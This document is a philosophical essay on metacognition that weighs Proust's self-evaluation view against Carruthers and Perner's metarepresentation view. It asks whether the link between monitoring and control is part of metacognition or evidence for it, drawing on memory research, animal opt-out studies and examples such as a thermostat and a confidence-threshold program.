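# Is the Link Between Monitoring and Control Part of Metacognition, or Evidence for It?

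## Monitoring, control and two ways to read their link

Metacognition is usually described as thinking about one's own thinking. A student revising for an exam does it when she asks herself whether she knows the material well enough to stop. A patient at the optician's does it when he reports that the letters look blurred through one lens and sharp through the next, because the letters have not changed and he is describing his own vision. Both examples come from *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a survey of the psychology and neuroscience of metacognition. For Fleming, metacognition is the set of mechanisms by which people form beliefs about their other mental operations. Forming those beliefs is monitoring. People can then use the beliefs to regulate themselves, which is metacognitive control, or share them with others.

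Accounts of metacognition usually treat monitoring and control together because monitoring can guide control, as when the student judges that she does not yet know the material and so goes back to it. Some philosophers hold that this link is part of what metacognition is. Others hold that metacognition is the representing of one's own mental states, and that the link is only evidence of such representing. If a monkey or a small child declines a hard question, what a researcher should conclude about its mind depends on which view is right.

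### Nelson and Narens's two levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognitive processes into an object level and a meta level, borrowing the terms from Hilbert's metamathematics and Carnap's metalanguage. The object level does the cognitive work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level supervises it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. In monitoring, the meta level receives information about how the search is going. In control, it changes the state of the search or the process itself, and so starts, continues or stops it. Control needs a separate monitoring channel because speaking into a handset gives the speaker no information from the other end.

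They add that the meta level contains a model of the object level, a simulation that monitoring keeps up to date. They base this on Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process from its present state to a goal. The object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens also draw three arrangements that lack part of this structure. The first is a mechanism with no feedback. The second is a spy, or a time traveller forbidden to affect history, who gathers information but can change nothing. The third is two heads of department who discuss their departments as equals, so that neither is above the other.

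Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. She decides how well she needs to know each item, which they call her norm of study, and sets it higher if the test is some way off, to allow for forgetting. She studies an item and judges how well she has mastered it. If the judgement falls short of the norm, she picks a strategy, studies more and judges again. She stops once her judgement reaches the norm, but that judgement can differ greatly from her actual mastery. In an experiment, Nelson and Leonesio let college students study each item for as long as they liked and told them to continue until they were sure of a perfect score. The students then recalled 49% of the items.

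Nelson and Narens stress that inaccurate monitoring can still steer behaviour. In their earliest experiments, people judged which of the answers they could not recall they would later recognise. The judgements were very stable when the experimenters asked again, but they barely predicted what people did recognise. Nelson and Narens compared them to the image in a fun-house mirror, which is the same each time one looks and wrong each time. People may well rely on such judgements when they decide whether to study, search or give up.

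The framework has since spread beyond memory research. Oh and Gobet (2025) turned it into a procedure for language models in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, and computer scientists had earlier reduced it to an abstract definition. In that definition, a component X monitors and controls a component Y, which may be X itself, if information about Y's state flows to X and control flows from X to Y. The relation is metacognitive if Y is a cognitive component.

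This definition is deliberately minimal. It does not require X to contain a model of Y, or the two to sit at distinct levels, and the information may take any form. A reasoning program might find both a statement and its negation in its store, write a note that the contradiction exists, and stop drawing conclusions from either. Another might start learning afresh when its rewards drop, without any explicit statement about its own condition. Both programs satisfy the definition. People who favour it think the difference between them concerns how a system monitors itself and has no bearing on whether the system is metacognitive.

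Read literally, the definition also has a gap, because both flows can exist while neither affects the other. Suppose a student judges how well she knows each word on a list, but moves on to the next word whenever a timer rings. She monitors and controls her learning, yet her judgements don't affect what she does. Her case lacks coupling, the relation in which the information that comes up affects the influence that goes down. Real students do show signs of coupling, though it comes in degrees. Nelson and Leonesio found that people spend longer on the items they expect to be harder, but the correlation was far from perfect, so something besides their judgement also affected their study time.

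### Part of the thing, or a sign of it

Acids illustrate the difference between a part of something and a sign of it. On the schoolbook definition, an acid is a substance that gives up hydrogen ions. Giving up hydrogen ions is therefore a constitutive condition: it is part of what an acid is, and nothing can be an acid without it. Acids also turn litmus paper red, but this is only evidence, however reliable the test. An acid that nobody tests is still an acid, and litmus paper may be red because someone dipped it in ink. The paper reddens because the liquid is an acid, not the other way around.

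A philosopher can hold that coupling is part of metacognition without holding that coupling alone is sufficient for it. Four equal sides, for example, are part of being a square, but a rhombus also has them.

On the self-evaluation view, metacognition consists in evaluating one's own cognitive activity in order to regulate it, which does not require representing mental states as such. The philosopher Joëlle Proust is the view's main defender, and Proust (2019) writes that metacognition "consists in" abilities to control and monitor one's own cognitive activity, which makes control part of metacognition. On the metarepresentation view, metacognition consists in representing one's own mental states, as in the thought that one believes it is raining. Such a thought is a metarepresentation, meaning a representation of a representation, and control is evidence that the thinker has thoughts of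 this kind. Carruthers argues in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that a process may monitor and control other processes without representing them as mental. He thinks that using the word "metacognition" for both this and metarepresentation has hidden the difference.

Two imaginary cases show how the views disagree. In the first, a woman with a brain injury can still think, correctly, "I remember that name" or "I have forgotten that one", but these thoughts no longer affect what she studies or how long she searches her memory. She is close to Nelson and Narens's spy. On the self-evaluation view, which makes coupling part of metacognition, she has lost her metacognition about memory. On the metarepresentation view, metacognition is representing one's own states, so she still has it and has lost only one of its usual signs. In the second case, an animal's memory search stops whenever a signal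 of poor progress arrives, but the animal never has a thought about its memory. It has metacognition on the self-evaluation view but not on the metarepresentation view.

Both sides can cite Nelson and Narens because the model they put at the meta level can be read in two ways. If the model represents the search as a search, or the memory as a memory, then it is a metarepresentation, and the framework includes what Carruthers requires. If it is only a quantity that rises and falls with the progress of the search, it can do the steering that Conant and Ashby had in mind without representing anything as mental. Nelson and Narens wanted to build testable models of memory, and they do not choose between these readings. The X and Y definition drops the model, which in effect favors the self-evaluation view.

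### Coupling inside, behaviour outside

Observers cannot see coupling, because it is a relation inside a system, but they can see control behaviour, meaning action that suggests coupling. Examples are declining a hard question, asking for a hint and going back over a page.

Monitoring and the behavior that seems to reveal it can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a person who retrieves an answer, lacks confidence in it, keeps searching, finds nothing better, lowers her standard and gives her original answer. Monitoring shaped every step, but an onlooker sees only somebody answering slowly. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, the philosopher Langland-Hassan considers the opposite case, using an opt-out task in which the subject may decline a trial for a small sure reward instead of risking an error. The subject has to touch the longest of nine lines. It could learn to touch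 the longest line when that line stands out, and to press the key for declining when the two longest are nearly equal. That would look like declining out of doubt, but the rule is only about lines on a screen. Experimenters can check for this particular rule by switching to new kinds of problem.

Nelson and Narens warn that a person's reported confidence is not a direct measure of her internal confidence. For example, she may think of two plausible answers and have high confidence in each, but the experimenter accepts only one. After giving one answer, she reports low confidence in it because she knows the other may be right. Nelson and Narens treat what people report about their own minds as data that a theory has to explain.

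On both views, then, behaviour is only evidence, and the dispute is over what it is evidence of. On the self-evaluation view, showing that a coupling of monitoring and control produced the behaviour is enough to establish metacognition. A defender of the metarepresentation view must also show that the subject represented its own mental state, and this further inference can fail even when the coupling is beyond doubt. Carruthers remarks that people in opt-out experiments explain their choices by saying they felt uncertain, although the process that produced the choice may have involved no thought about uncertainty. This is one reason why Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, criticise animal behaviour researchers for adopting metacognitive explanations too quickly.

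### The triviality objection and four cases

Even simple systems can estimate uncertainty. Fleming notes that neuroscientists study representations of uncertainty in the visual and motor systems, well below the level of a person's beliefs about herself, and he distinguishes these from her confidence in her own decisions. If an estimate of uncertainty were enough for metacognition, every glance would be metacognitive and the term would distinguish nothing. The obvious fix is to require coupling, meaning that the estimate must also regulate the process it concerns. But simple systems may meet this requirement too. Langland-Hassan points out that the basic mechanisms of bodily action already predict, compare and correct, and that a loose enough criterion would count swatting a fly or jumping rope as metacognition. The triviality objection is that a proposed criterion for metacognition includes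 systems so simple that the label becomes meaningless. It remains open whether requiring coupling answers this objection or still includes nearly as many simple systems.

Four cases make it easier to say what a criterion admits and what it excludes.

A student learning a list of foreign words stops when she feels that she knows it. This is a metacognitive feeling, one that arises from a cognitive task and can guide what a person does next. Almost everyone will call her metacognitive, so her case is useful for ruling out any criterion that excludes her. But it cannot settle the dispute, because it has the features both sides care about. Her feeling regulates her studying, and she very probably also thinks "I know these now".

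A thermostat, by contrast, ought not to count as metacognitive. It registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on and off accordingly, so it has coupling and, unlike the first of Nelson and Narens's contrasting arrangements, feedback. In a thin sense it even has a model, because the bend of the metal strip in an old thermostat represents the room's temperature. The X and Y definition excludes it only because a heated room is not a cognitive component, and the definition leaves "cognitive" undefined.

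The third case is an arm movement corrected in flight. When a person reaches for a cup, the nervous system predicts where the hand should be, compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and adjusts the movement before the hand arrives. All of this can happen without the person noticing. This case is harder than the thermostat because Y is a process in a nervous system, one that uses predictions and, according to much current research, estimates of uncertainty. If motor planning counts as cognition, the movement fully meets the X and Y definition. Anyone who denies that it counts needs a reason other than wanting to keep arm movements out.

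The last case is a question-answering program that gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 and withholds any answer below 0.7. Nelson and Narens's model of human recall is similar, in that a person checks a retrieved answer against a confidence threshold before giving it. In people, the threshold can change while memory stays the same. Marijuana makes people give more wrong answers, and climbers at high altitude on Everest gave fewer, but the number of correct answers did not change in either case. In the program, the threshold is a single line of code. The meaning of the program's confidence number is also unclear. Fleming distinguishes uncertainty about something in the world from confidence in one's own decision, but a program that gives "rain tomorrow" a value of 0.6 may be using one number for both the chance of rain and the chance that its answer is right. If so, the code doesn't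 determine whether the program is estimating the weather or evaluating itself.

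## Metacognition as self-evaluation that regulates thinking

Joëlle Proust has argued for some two decades that a creature can monitor and control its own thinking without any idea that it has a mind. Her early paper *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* describes a system that serves one task and uses quantities to track feedback from its own activity. A species that understands minds can redescribe this tracking in mental terms, but the tracking does not depend on the description. Her 2013 book *The Philosophy of Metacognition* develops the idea into a theory, and *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) defends it with evidence from animals, children and neuroscience.

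The dispute is partly about what "meta" means. In *The Meanings of Metacognition*, a review of Proust's book, Nagel (2014) observes that the prefix can suggest something about ordinary cognition or something above it. People who take it to mean "about" think of knowledge of mental states, which draws on a general ability to attribute such states to anyone. Proust takes it to mean "above", and she thinks that evaluating one's own thinking differs in kind from attributing mental states, even to oneself. Proust complains that defining metacognition as second-order thought settles a theoretical question by definition. Her own definition is open to a similar complaint because it includes control from the start. The case for including it has to come from how the capacity works.

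### Searching for a name

Suppose a man meets a former neighbour on a railway platform and cannot think of her surname. As he searches his memory, fragments and rival names come to mind, quickly or slowly, and either settle on one candidate or keep shifting. On Proust's account, his brain compares this activity with that of earlier searches that succeeded. If the match is close, he feels that he knows the name and keeps searching. If the search stays slow and scattered, the feeling fades, and he gives up or asks her. His brain then uses the outcome to adjust the standard for later searches, so over the years his feelings become a fairly good guide to his chances of remembering.

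In a blog post, *How does metacognition work?*, Proust uses a similar case to compare her explanation with two others. On an old view, which she traces to Descartes, the man looks inward at the content of his memory and sees that the name is there. Carruthers holds that he infers what he knows from his sensations and background beliefs, much as he would interpret another person. Proust thinks he has no access to the content while he can't recall the name, and that he predicts success from how the search is going. She cites findings that people can have a strong feeling of knowing whether the fragments that come to mind are right or wrong. If they were inspecting the stored name, wrong fragments would not mislead them. The findings count less against Carruthers's view, since inferences also go wrong when the clues are bad.

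Proust calls her explanation the vehicle theory. The vehicle of a thought is whatever carries it, as ink carries a sentence. She relies on experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, which she reports as showing that people judge their own memory mostly by features of the process of remembering, such as how many candidate answers a question brings up, how long it takes for anything to come to mind, and how long the whole attempt takes. A person can judge that a letter is long and was written in haste without knowing the language. In the same way, the man can have good evidence about how his search is going without having any about the name itself.

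Comparing a search with past ones requires a learned standard. Proust takes this idea from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts its behaviour to the consequences. Feedback usually comes from external consequences, such as food, but it can also come from the activity itself. In the model she draws on, the signal is the difference between the agent's present confidence and the confidence it has learned to expect. For example, with invented figures, if the man's confidence is usually 0.7 when he searches for a familiar person's name and today it is 0.4, the signal is −0.3, which counts against continuing.

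For this to work well, he has to learn to judge realistically how good he is at names in general, which psychologists call calibration. He also has to learn to tell the searches that will succeed from those that will fail, which they call resolution. Finally, he has to learn to decide how confident he must be before he acts. That depends on his memory and on the stakes, such as how embarrassing it would be to call her by the wrong name and how soon her train leaves.

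### Feelings as guides

As Proust summarizes Koriat's cross-over principle, unconscious rules of thumb produce metacognitive feelings, which are conscious signals. A man trying to recall a surname cannot consult the delay before the first fragment of it came to mind, and he would not know how to interpret that delay if he could. But he can notice the feeling that the name is on the tip of his tongue, and either act on it or ignore it because he knows that such feelings have often misled him about surnames.

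Proust argues that a feeling suits this job better than a thought such as "I know her name". A feeling varies in strength and can be pleasant or unpleasant, so it can push a decision a little or a lot, in either direction. She also describes feelings as a common currency for decisions, since one feeling can compete directly with others that bear on what to do, such as tiredness or embarrassment.

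Monitoring and control of this sort make up procedural metacognition, a kind of know-how. Proust contrasts it with conceptual metacognition, which rests on beliefs and theories about oneself and the task. The man engages in conceptual metacognition if he reasons that he has always been bad at surnames, so there is no point in trying. Adults do both, and they often use their beliefs about themselves to interpret what they feel. Other philosophers have found further uses for the procedural kind. Nicholas Shea proposes that when someone draws an inference, an epistemic feeling (what Proust calls a metacognitive or noetic feeling) gives her the sense that the conclusion follows from the premises.

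The least settled part of the account is why the feelings should be conscious. Expert typists correct their errors unconsciously, and in her replies to readers of *How does metacognition work?* Proust accepts that similar unconscious mechanisms control thinking. She says that why the feelings are at least sometimes conscious is a difficult question she was still trying to answer. She also reports the neuroscientist Chris Frith's proposal that monitoring produces conscious feelings only when they have a further social use, such as conveying to others how sure one is. By 2019 she was giving consciousness a larger role, partly to answer the charge of triviality. But if a memory search can correct itself unconsciously, coupling does not require feelings, which would then be one of several means of regulating thought.

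### What the loop has that a thought about a thought lacks

Proust has named three properties that she finds in metacognition and not in metarepresentation.

The first is causal contiguity. Monitoring and control belong to one causal loop, in which a search produces feedback that helps to evaluate it, and the evaluation acts on the search. A thought about a thought needs no such connection. The man on the platform can think that his neighbour once believed the house was haunted, although her belief ended years ago and nothing he thinks can change it.

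The second, which she calls epistemic transparency, is that control and monitoring share their content. He sets out to find this surname and assesses whether he is finding it. In metarepresentation the two contents can differ. A person can report that a physicist believes quarks have colour without having any view about quarks or even understanding the claim.

The third, procedural reflexivity, is turning back on oneself by acting on oneself. The memory search is reflexive in this sense because it changes in response to its own progress, without referring to anyone. The word "I" produces another kind of reflexivity, because a thought that contains it refers to its own thinker. Proust adds that the system must have the intrinsic function of affecting itself, which most naturally means that affecting itself by accident is not enough. For example, lunch affects a student's memory in the afternoon,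 but digestion does not have the function of improving recall.

Metarepresentation has properties that metacognition lacks. It can repeat without limit, as when she thinks that he thinks that she thinks he has forgotten. It also combines freely with other beliefs. From the thought "I have forgotten her surname", the man can conclude that he should apologise or see a doctor. A sense that the search is going badly affects the search but, on Proust's view, does not enter into reasoning in this open-ended way. Feelings that serve as a common currency do have wider effects, since they bear on every decision in which the man weighs his chances. Proust can reply that they affect those decisions through their strength, while an inference depends on the content of a thought.

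These contrasts show that a thought about a thought can occur outside a regulatory loop, but such a thought could still be part of one. To rule this out, Proust needs the claim that the signals in the loop concern only the vehicle. In his commentary on her book, Langland-Hassan objects that her theory is computational, and the same computations could run in different materials. It would be a mistake, he argues, to say that the later stages represent neural properties when neurons are only one way of building the system. But speed, coherence and the number of rival candidates are not specifically neural. In a system made of something else, they would still be features of how it processes a question rather than of what the question is about.

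### Two accumulators and two probabilities

Proust's 2013 book proposes a "double accumulator" model of how the mind computes how sure a person should be. In Langland-Hassan's description, a woman has to say which of two lines is longer. One accumulator gathers evidence for each answer, and she chooses the answer whose evidence first reaches a threshold. The other adjusts that threshold according to how often she has been right or wrong when she acted on it. If she has been answering after ten units of evidence and got four of her last ten answers wrong, the threshold might rise to fourteen, and she would look for longer before answering. The information that determines which line she judges longer is therefore different from the information that determines how sure she ought to be.

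Proust makes a related distinction between estimating that a reward has probability *p* and estimating that one is right with probability *p*. The two probabilities usually match because experimenters reward correct answers. But if an experimenter rewards only half of the correct answers, chosen at random, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time gets a reward 40 per cent of the time.

The two estimates also play different roles in a decision. Suppose that a correct answer earns three tokens, an error costs one, and declining earns one for certain. Answering is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) tokens on average, which is more than one token when *p* is above 0.5. If the prize for a correct answer falls to two tokens, *p* has to be above two thirds. A woman with a 0.6 chance of being right in both cases should answer for three tokens and decline for two. Proust reports that people in memory experiments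 with the same level of uncertainty answer or decline according to the pay-offs, while their relative confidence in the different items stays the same.

The separation is not complete, as she acknowledges. A large prize makes people try harder, and they treat their own effort as a reason for confidence, so the expected reward affects how likely they think they are to be right. But the distinction requires only that the two quantities differ, not that they be causally independent.

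All this can happen without the woman thinking "I am right with probability 0.6". On the self-evaluation view, the quantity is an estimate of her own correctness because it depends on her record of success and adjusts how she decides. Langland-Hassan points out that one could describe the same mechanism as representing the world instead of the woman. The threshold-setting accumulator might be estimating how difficult a question can be before it is no longer worth answering. He calls this objection Perner's Challenge, after the psychologist Josef Perner, who argued that judging a task to be difficult shows no more self-awareness than judging a room to be hot. Both judgements depend on the state of the person who makes them without being about that state.

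Part of an answer comes from an experiment in which rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes made an error when given the same stimulus. Proust reports that their confidence differed between the two cases. The difficulty of the stimulus cannot explain this, because the stimulus was the same. Perner could say that the animal detects how difficult the stimulus is for it at that moment, but this comes close to saying that it detects how well its own processing is going. He could still insist that the animal does not represent its processing as something mental. Proust agrees, so they now disagree about what metacognition requires, not about what the accumulator does.

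Langland-Hassan suggests a different solution. Gareth Evans and later philosophers have proposed that people learn about their own beliefs by looking outwards. To find out whether she believes that it is raining, a woman considers whether it is raining, and if she finds that it is, she concludes that she believes it. But she cannot learn from any fact about the weather in San Francisco that she has no idea whether it is raining there. Langland-Hassan thinks she could learn this from difficulty, through the rule that if a question is very difficult, one should believe that one does not know the answer. Animals that respond to difficulty would then have a component of full self-knowledge, even if their task is entirely about the world. Proust would have to give up too much to accept this, because she holds that procedural metacognition counts as metacognition in its own right, and in her book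 she dismisses the outward-looking method as shallow and purely verbal.

### Monitoring that guides nothing

A student walks out of her last exam sure that she has failed. Her feeling came from a cognitive task, concerns how well she performed, and is accurate. But she has handed in her paper, there is no resit, and she will never hear the result, so she can do nothing about the thinking she is judging. Most people would still say she is evaluating her own thinking, and Proust's metacognitive feelings include retrospective ones, such as the sense that an answer just given was right. If the coupling of monitoring and control is part of metacognition, her case needs an explanation.

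On a strict version of the requirement, monitoring is metacognitive only when it actually affects the thinking it concerns. The student then has no metacognition about her exam. If the same feeling had come ten minutes before the end, however, she would have gone back to her weakest answer, and the feeling would have counted as metacognitive. Two feelings with the same origin and the same accuracy would thus differ in kind because of when they occurred. Proust has no reason to accept this, since she defines metacognition as a set of abilities, and people have abilities that they are not exercising. She also holds that agents may decide not to use their metacognitive feelings.

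A more lenient version requires only that the monitoring be disposed to guide thinking, as the student's would have done if she had had the opportunity. This gives the right result for her, but suppose her friend was so exhausted that she would have stared at the page even with an hour left. The friend's feeling that she has failed has the same source and is just as accurate, but it isn't disposed to guide her thinking. The dispositional version may also admit too much, because almost any state of mind would affect a person's thinking in some circumstances, such as when somebody offered her money to act on it. A defender has to say which circumstances are relevant, and that is hard to do without mentioning what the monitoring is for.

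The third option is a functional version, on which monitoring is metacognitive if it comes from a mechanism that has the function of guiding thought, whether or not it can do so on a given occasion. A smoke alarm in an empty house still has the function of warning people. Both students have metacognition on this version, which also fits Proust's writings best. Procedural reflexivity already includes an intrinsic function, and in *How does metacognition work?* she replies to a critic that metacognition is defined by its function rather than by its control structure.

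This route changes what the self-evaluation view implies about the woman with the brain injury, who seemed to have lost her metacognition because her thoughts about her memory no longer guide her. If those thoughts still come from a mechanism whose function is to guide her, she still has metacognition in a damaged form, and the self-evaluation and metarepresentation views no longer disagree about her. They still disagree about the animal that adjusts its search in response to its own progress but never has a thought about its memory.

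If functions come from evolution or learning, then an exact duplicate of the student that came into existence a moment ago would have no metacognition, although it would feel and behave exactly as she does. Philosophers who explain functions by history face this problem in many areas, and some accept the result. That is harder to do for metacognition, because the duplicate would decline the same hard questions and revise the same weak answers.

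Monitoring may also have more than one function. According to Santiago Arango-Muñoz, metacognitive feelings can lead someone to act mentally or to think about her own mental states. A feeling of visual uncertainty, for example, can lead her to look again or to think about her eyesight. If Frith is right that conscious feelings serve communication, the function of the student's feeling might be to let her warn her parents. Her monitoring would then have a function other than controlling her own thinking.

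Proust's account of learning offers a reply. Outcomes reset the standards for future evaluations, so a judgement made after the event can still affect later thinking. An ordinary student gets her marks, discovers that she was too pessimistic or too optimistic, and prepares differently the next time. This explains why a mechanism would keep producing evaluations after a task is over, and it makes the student who never hears her result an exception. But the reply shows only that monitoring usually exists for the sake of control, not that monitoring with another purpose, such as telling others how much to trust one's testimony, could not be metacognition. To reach that stronger conclusion, a defender has to argue that a creature that monitored its thinking only for such a purpose would merely be reporting on it, and on the metarepresentation view those reports would be the clearest cases of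 metacognition.

### Nagel on how feelings get their meaning

Nagel agrees with Proust that metacognitive feelings have a special role in self-evaluation and that they provide know-how. But she thinks they can play this role only when people attribute mental states to themselves. Her argument concerns fluency, the ease of processing information, which Proust treats as the central metacognitive signal.

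Nagel first sets aside cases where the feeling of ease has no effect. As darkness falls and visual signals become noisier, the nervous system automatically gives them less weight and relies more on touch and hearing. A person may notice that it has become harder to see, but that feeling plays no part in the shift. To learn what the feeling contributes, researchers have to separate it from the processing that produces it.

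Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Pilot work had indicated that most people would find six easy and twelve difficult. Those who had to find twelve examples later rated themselves as less assertive than those who had to find six, even though they had produced twice as many. They apparently took the difficulty as evidence that they were not very assertive. In a final experiment, people did the task while listening to music. When the experimenters suggested that the music interfered with recall, those who had struggled to find twelve examples no longer rated themselves lower.

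Other experiments have reversed how people interpret ease. People tend to believe trivia statements more readily when the letters stand out sharply from the background. Unkelbach gave participants a short training in which the easily legible statements were false, and afterwards they associated ease with falsehood. They had learned about ease in general, not just about colours, because the reversal carried over to a test in which every statement appeared in black on white and some were easier to process only because they had flashed on the screen earlier.

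Nagel concludes that feelings of ease have no built-in meaning. People learn what ease signifies, much as a cat learns that the sound of a tin opener means food. In people, she argues, this involves beliefs about how the feeling relates to a mental state such as perceiving or recalling. Someone who finds a new trivia statement unexpectedly easy to process takes herself to be remembering it and therefore believes it. Proust, by contrast, had argued that the feeling does not represent a particular mental state, because if it did, people would not apply it so indiscriminately. They rely on it even for judgements it guides poorly, such as how well they will remember what they are now studying. Nagel replies that even if the feeling does not represent any particular state, it might guide thinking only when the person takes it to be about one.

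Her evidence does not establish that conclusion. Nobody can judge how assertive they are without psychological concepts, so Schwarz's experiment could hardly have shown people doing so. Unkelbach's participants reported no awareness that colour contrast affected their judgements. They may have interpreted their sense of ease unconsciously, but a learned association between ease and falsehood would explain the result equally well. Similarly, the cat needs no beliefs about its hearing to expect its dinner. The experiment with music is harder for Proust to explain, because a bare association should not disappear when someone suggests another cause for the difficulty. She can attribute the change to conceptual metacognition, since she allows that people use their theories about themselves to interpret what they feel. The result is therefore compatible with her account but does not support it.

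The best test would be a creature that uses such feelings but cannot attribute mental states. Nagel doubts that animals provide one. She cites the comparative psychologist Nate Kornell, who argues that animals may detect their own hesitation without any feeling of certainty. An onlooker could also use cues such as response time and wavering, and researchers often think that people's judgements of certainty depend on them too. Proust replies that a delay visible from outside has an inner source, and that the agent uses it through a private feeling. This is plausible for people, but whether animals have that private feeling is still in doubt.

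Nagel also finds a tension within Proust's theory. Proust explains metacognitive feelings by their usefulness in prompting mental actions, such as persisting with a search or thinking more carefully. People have a much larger range of such actions than animals do. The more the theory stresses what the feelings enable people to do, the harder it becomes to show that animals have the same capacity. Proust could reply that deciding whether to continue or stop is enough for a shared capacity, however many more options people have, but that capacity would then be modest.

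### Greely's case against a special mechanism

Proust's theory explains how a person can have information about something she cannot bring to mind. For example, she may feel certain that she knows the capital of Peru before "Lima" occurs to her. In *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, Greely (2021) argues against one family of explanations for such feelings, which he calls evaluativism. Evaluativists hold that the feelings belong to a distinct and primitive metacognitive mechanism with its own inputs, which are rules of thumb that correlate with the presence of content the person cannot access directly. Greely judges the position unmotivated, unsupported and ill-conceived, and sees no reason to posit a distinct mechanism.

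There is good reason to doubt that using indirect information requires a special mechanism. People use indirect signs all the time. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, and a driver judges from the sound of the engine that something is wrong. No one supposes that these judgements require a primitive mechanism. If ease and delay are also just signs, ordinary learning may be enough to connect them with success, and no special mechanism is needed just because the person cannot recall the name.

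Proust would probably begin her defence with the inputs, since the cues come from the activity of thinking and not from the outside world. She can also cite neurons in rats whose activity correlates with the accuracy of a choice rather than with the expected reward. These neurons are good evidence that brains contain a signal about the likelihood of being right, but weaker evidence for a special mechanism, because a general learning process given information about delay and coherence could produce the same signal. Proust's own account of how confidence develops relies on reinforcement learning, which is a very general learning process.

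Greely concedes that epistemic feelings may constitute a nonconceptual form of metacognition, and he thinks this would be a significant claim if true. The self-evaluation view needs little more than this concession and the claim that the feelings have the function of regulating thought. It does not need a separate mechanism. Greely's criticism does threaten Proust's further claim in the 2013 book that metacognition is a natural kind, with functional features independent of the ability to attribute mental states. If general learning produces the feelings, that independence needs another defence, and the most direct one would be evidence that creatures that cannot attribute mental states evaluate their own thinking.

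## Control as evidence that a mind represents its own states

Peter Carruthers and Josef Perner, two of the main defenders of the metarepresentation view, accept that a monkey or small child that lacks information acts sensibly when it declines a hard question. They deny that it must represent its own lack of information to do so.

### Attitude, self and content

A woman who thinks "I believe that the meeting is on Tuesday" has a thought with a self (the person she calls "I"), an attitude (believing) and a content (that the meeting is on Tuesday). She can change any part and keep the others. She could think instead that her colleague believes it, that she only hopes it, or that she believes the meeting is on Wednesday. Proust describes metarepresentation in much the same way, as requiring the thinker to have a concept of herself and to refer to the meaning of the representation she is thinking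 about.

The thought "she believes the meeting is on Tuesday" is about a mind because it includes an attitude, belief. "The meeting is on Tuesday" is a first-order thought, one about the world. If someone has moved the meeting to Wednesday, the first-order thought is false, but it can still be true that she believes the meeting is on Tuesday. Carruthers and Williams apply the distinction to uncertainty. "The left-hand line is longer" is first-order, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order. "The left-hand line is probably longer" expresses doubt but is still about the lines, and much of the dispute is over how much an animal could do with thoughts like that one.

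As Langland-Hassan presents them, Perner and Carruthers require the thinker to apply concepts of mental states to her own mind. Carruthers and Williams are more lenient, allowing that a creature might monitor its own thinking without concepts, in a way that resembles perception. It might also think about its own thought without recognising it as a thought, as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a shadowy shape that is in fact a bear. But the creature still has to represent its own cognitive process, just as the walker represents the bear.

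This leniency narrows the disagreement with Proust. On her account, metacognitive feelings carry information about how a memory search is going. If the feelings represent the speed or coherence of the search, they represent a cognitive process, and Carruthers and Williams would have to call them metacognitive. So they have to argue that whatever guides an animal's choice represents something other than a cognitive process.

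### Two kinds of process with one name

In a 2014 comment on the work of J. David Smith and colleagues, who give opt-out tasks to monkeys, Carruthers distinguishes two concepts of metacognition. The first covers every executive process, meaning any process that monitors and controls other cognitive processes, such as directing attention, settling a conflict between responses, or holding a telephone number in working memory. The second covers only self-directed metarepresentation, in which a person represents her own mental states rather than other people's.

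People often both control their mental states and represent them. Carruthers adopts the theory that the brain broadcasts the contents of working memory to many systems at once, including the one that attributes mental states. When a man pictures his childhood kitchen, that system may classify the image as a memory, and he can then report it as one. But he may be able to use the image just as well without classifying it. Carruthers's evidence is that autistic people, who often have severe difficulty with metarepresentation, can still call up and use memories successfully.

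A process can also monitor something without representing it. Carruthers and Williams give the example of the attention system that keeps checking unattended sights and sounds and redirects a person's attention to any that are relevant enough. When a guest at a noisy party hears her name across the room and turns round, the system has monitored what she was hearing, but it assessed the relevance of the name, not anything about her hearing.

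Carruthers wants researchers to study both executive control and the representation of one's own mind, but separately. He thinks experiments already strongly support executive control in monkeys and apes, so the disputed question is whether these animals also represent their own minds. Carruthers and Williams add that psychologists who study people define metacognition as thought about thought. If comparative psychologists instead count any process that operates at a higher level than another, they are studying something else, and attention would be metacognitive simply because it modulates perception.

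The answer also matters for Carruthers's wider theory that people know their own minds through mindreading, the ability they use to interpret other people. An animal that could represent its own mental states but not those of others would be strong evidence against this theory. *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009), a reply from Smith's research group, points out that Carruthers accepts this. Executive control alone, in an animal that cannot represent others' mental states, would not be evidence against his theory.

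### From behaviour to a thought about oneself

The argument from behaviour to metarepresentation is an inference to the best explanation. A monkey that takes the easy trials and declines the hard ones is behaving as it would if it knew when it was uncertain and wanted to avoid errors. If no other explanation accounts for this behaviour as well, the monkey probably knows when it is uncertain. A doctor who infers measles from a rash reasons the same way, and she can go wrong by overlooking another illness that causes the same rash.

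Perner thinks the inference is especially unreliable when it concerns a subject's knowledge of its own mind. In *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?* (2012), Perner and Dienes compare two predictions. To predict whether a colleague will come to a meeting, a man has to consider whether she knows that it is taking place, so a correct prediction is some evidence that he has represented her knowledge. To predict whether he will go himself, he needs to know only that the meeting is taking place. Knowing that he knows would add nothing. Perner and Dienes make the same point about apes and young children who look into tubes more often when they have not seen which one contains the bait. Not knowing is enough to make them explore, so it is unclear what they would gain from knowing that they do not know.

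Knowledge of one's own mind can still be useful. Someone who knows that he forgets meetings may write the next one in his diary. But to find evidence of such knowledge, a researcher needs a task on which a subject that knows it lacks information would behave differently from one that merely lacks it.

Smith's group also cites people's reports. People choose much as macaques do in the same tasks, and they say they declined because they were uncertain. Carruthers doubts that such reports reveal what caused the choice, and he and Williams explain why. People interpret behaviour all the time, including their own, so someone looking back on her choice will correctly attribute it to uncertainty even if she was not aware of the uncertainty at the time. If she was aware of it, the uncertainty could still have made her decline without her awareness playing any part, and people are poor at identifying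 which of their mental states made them act.

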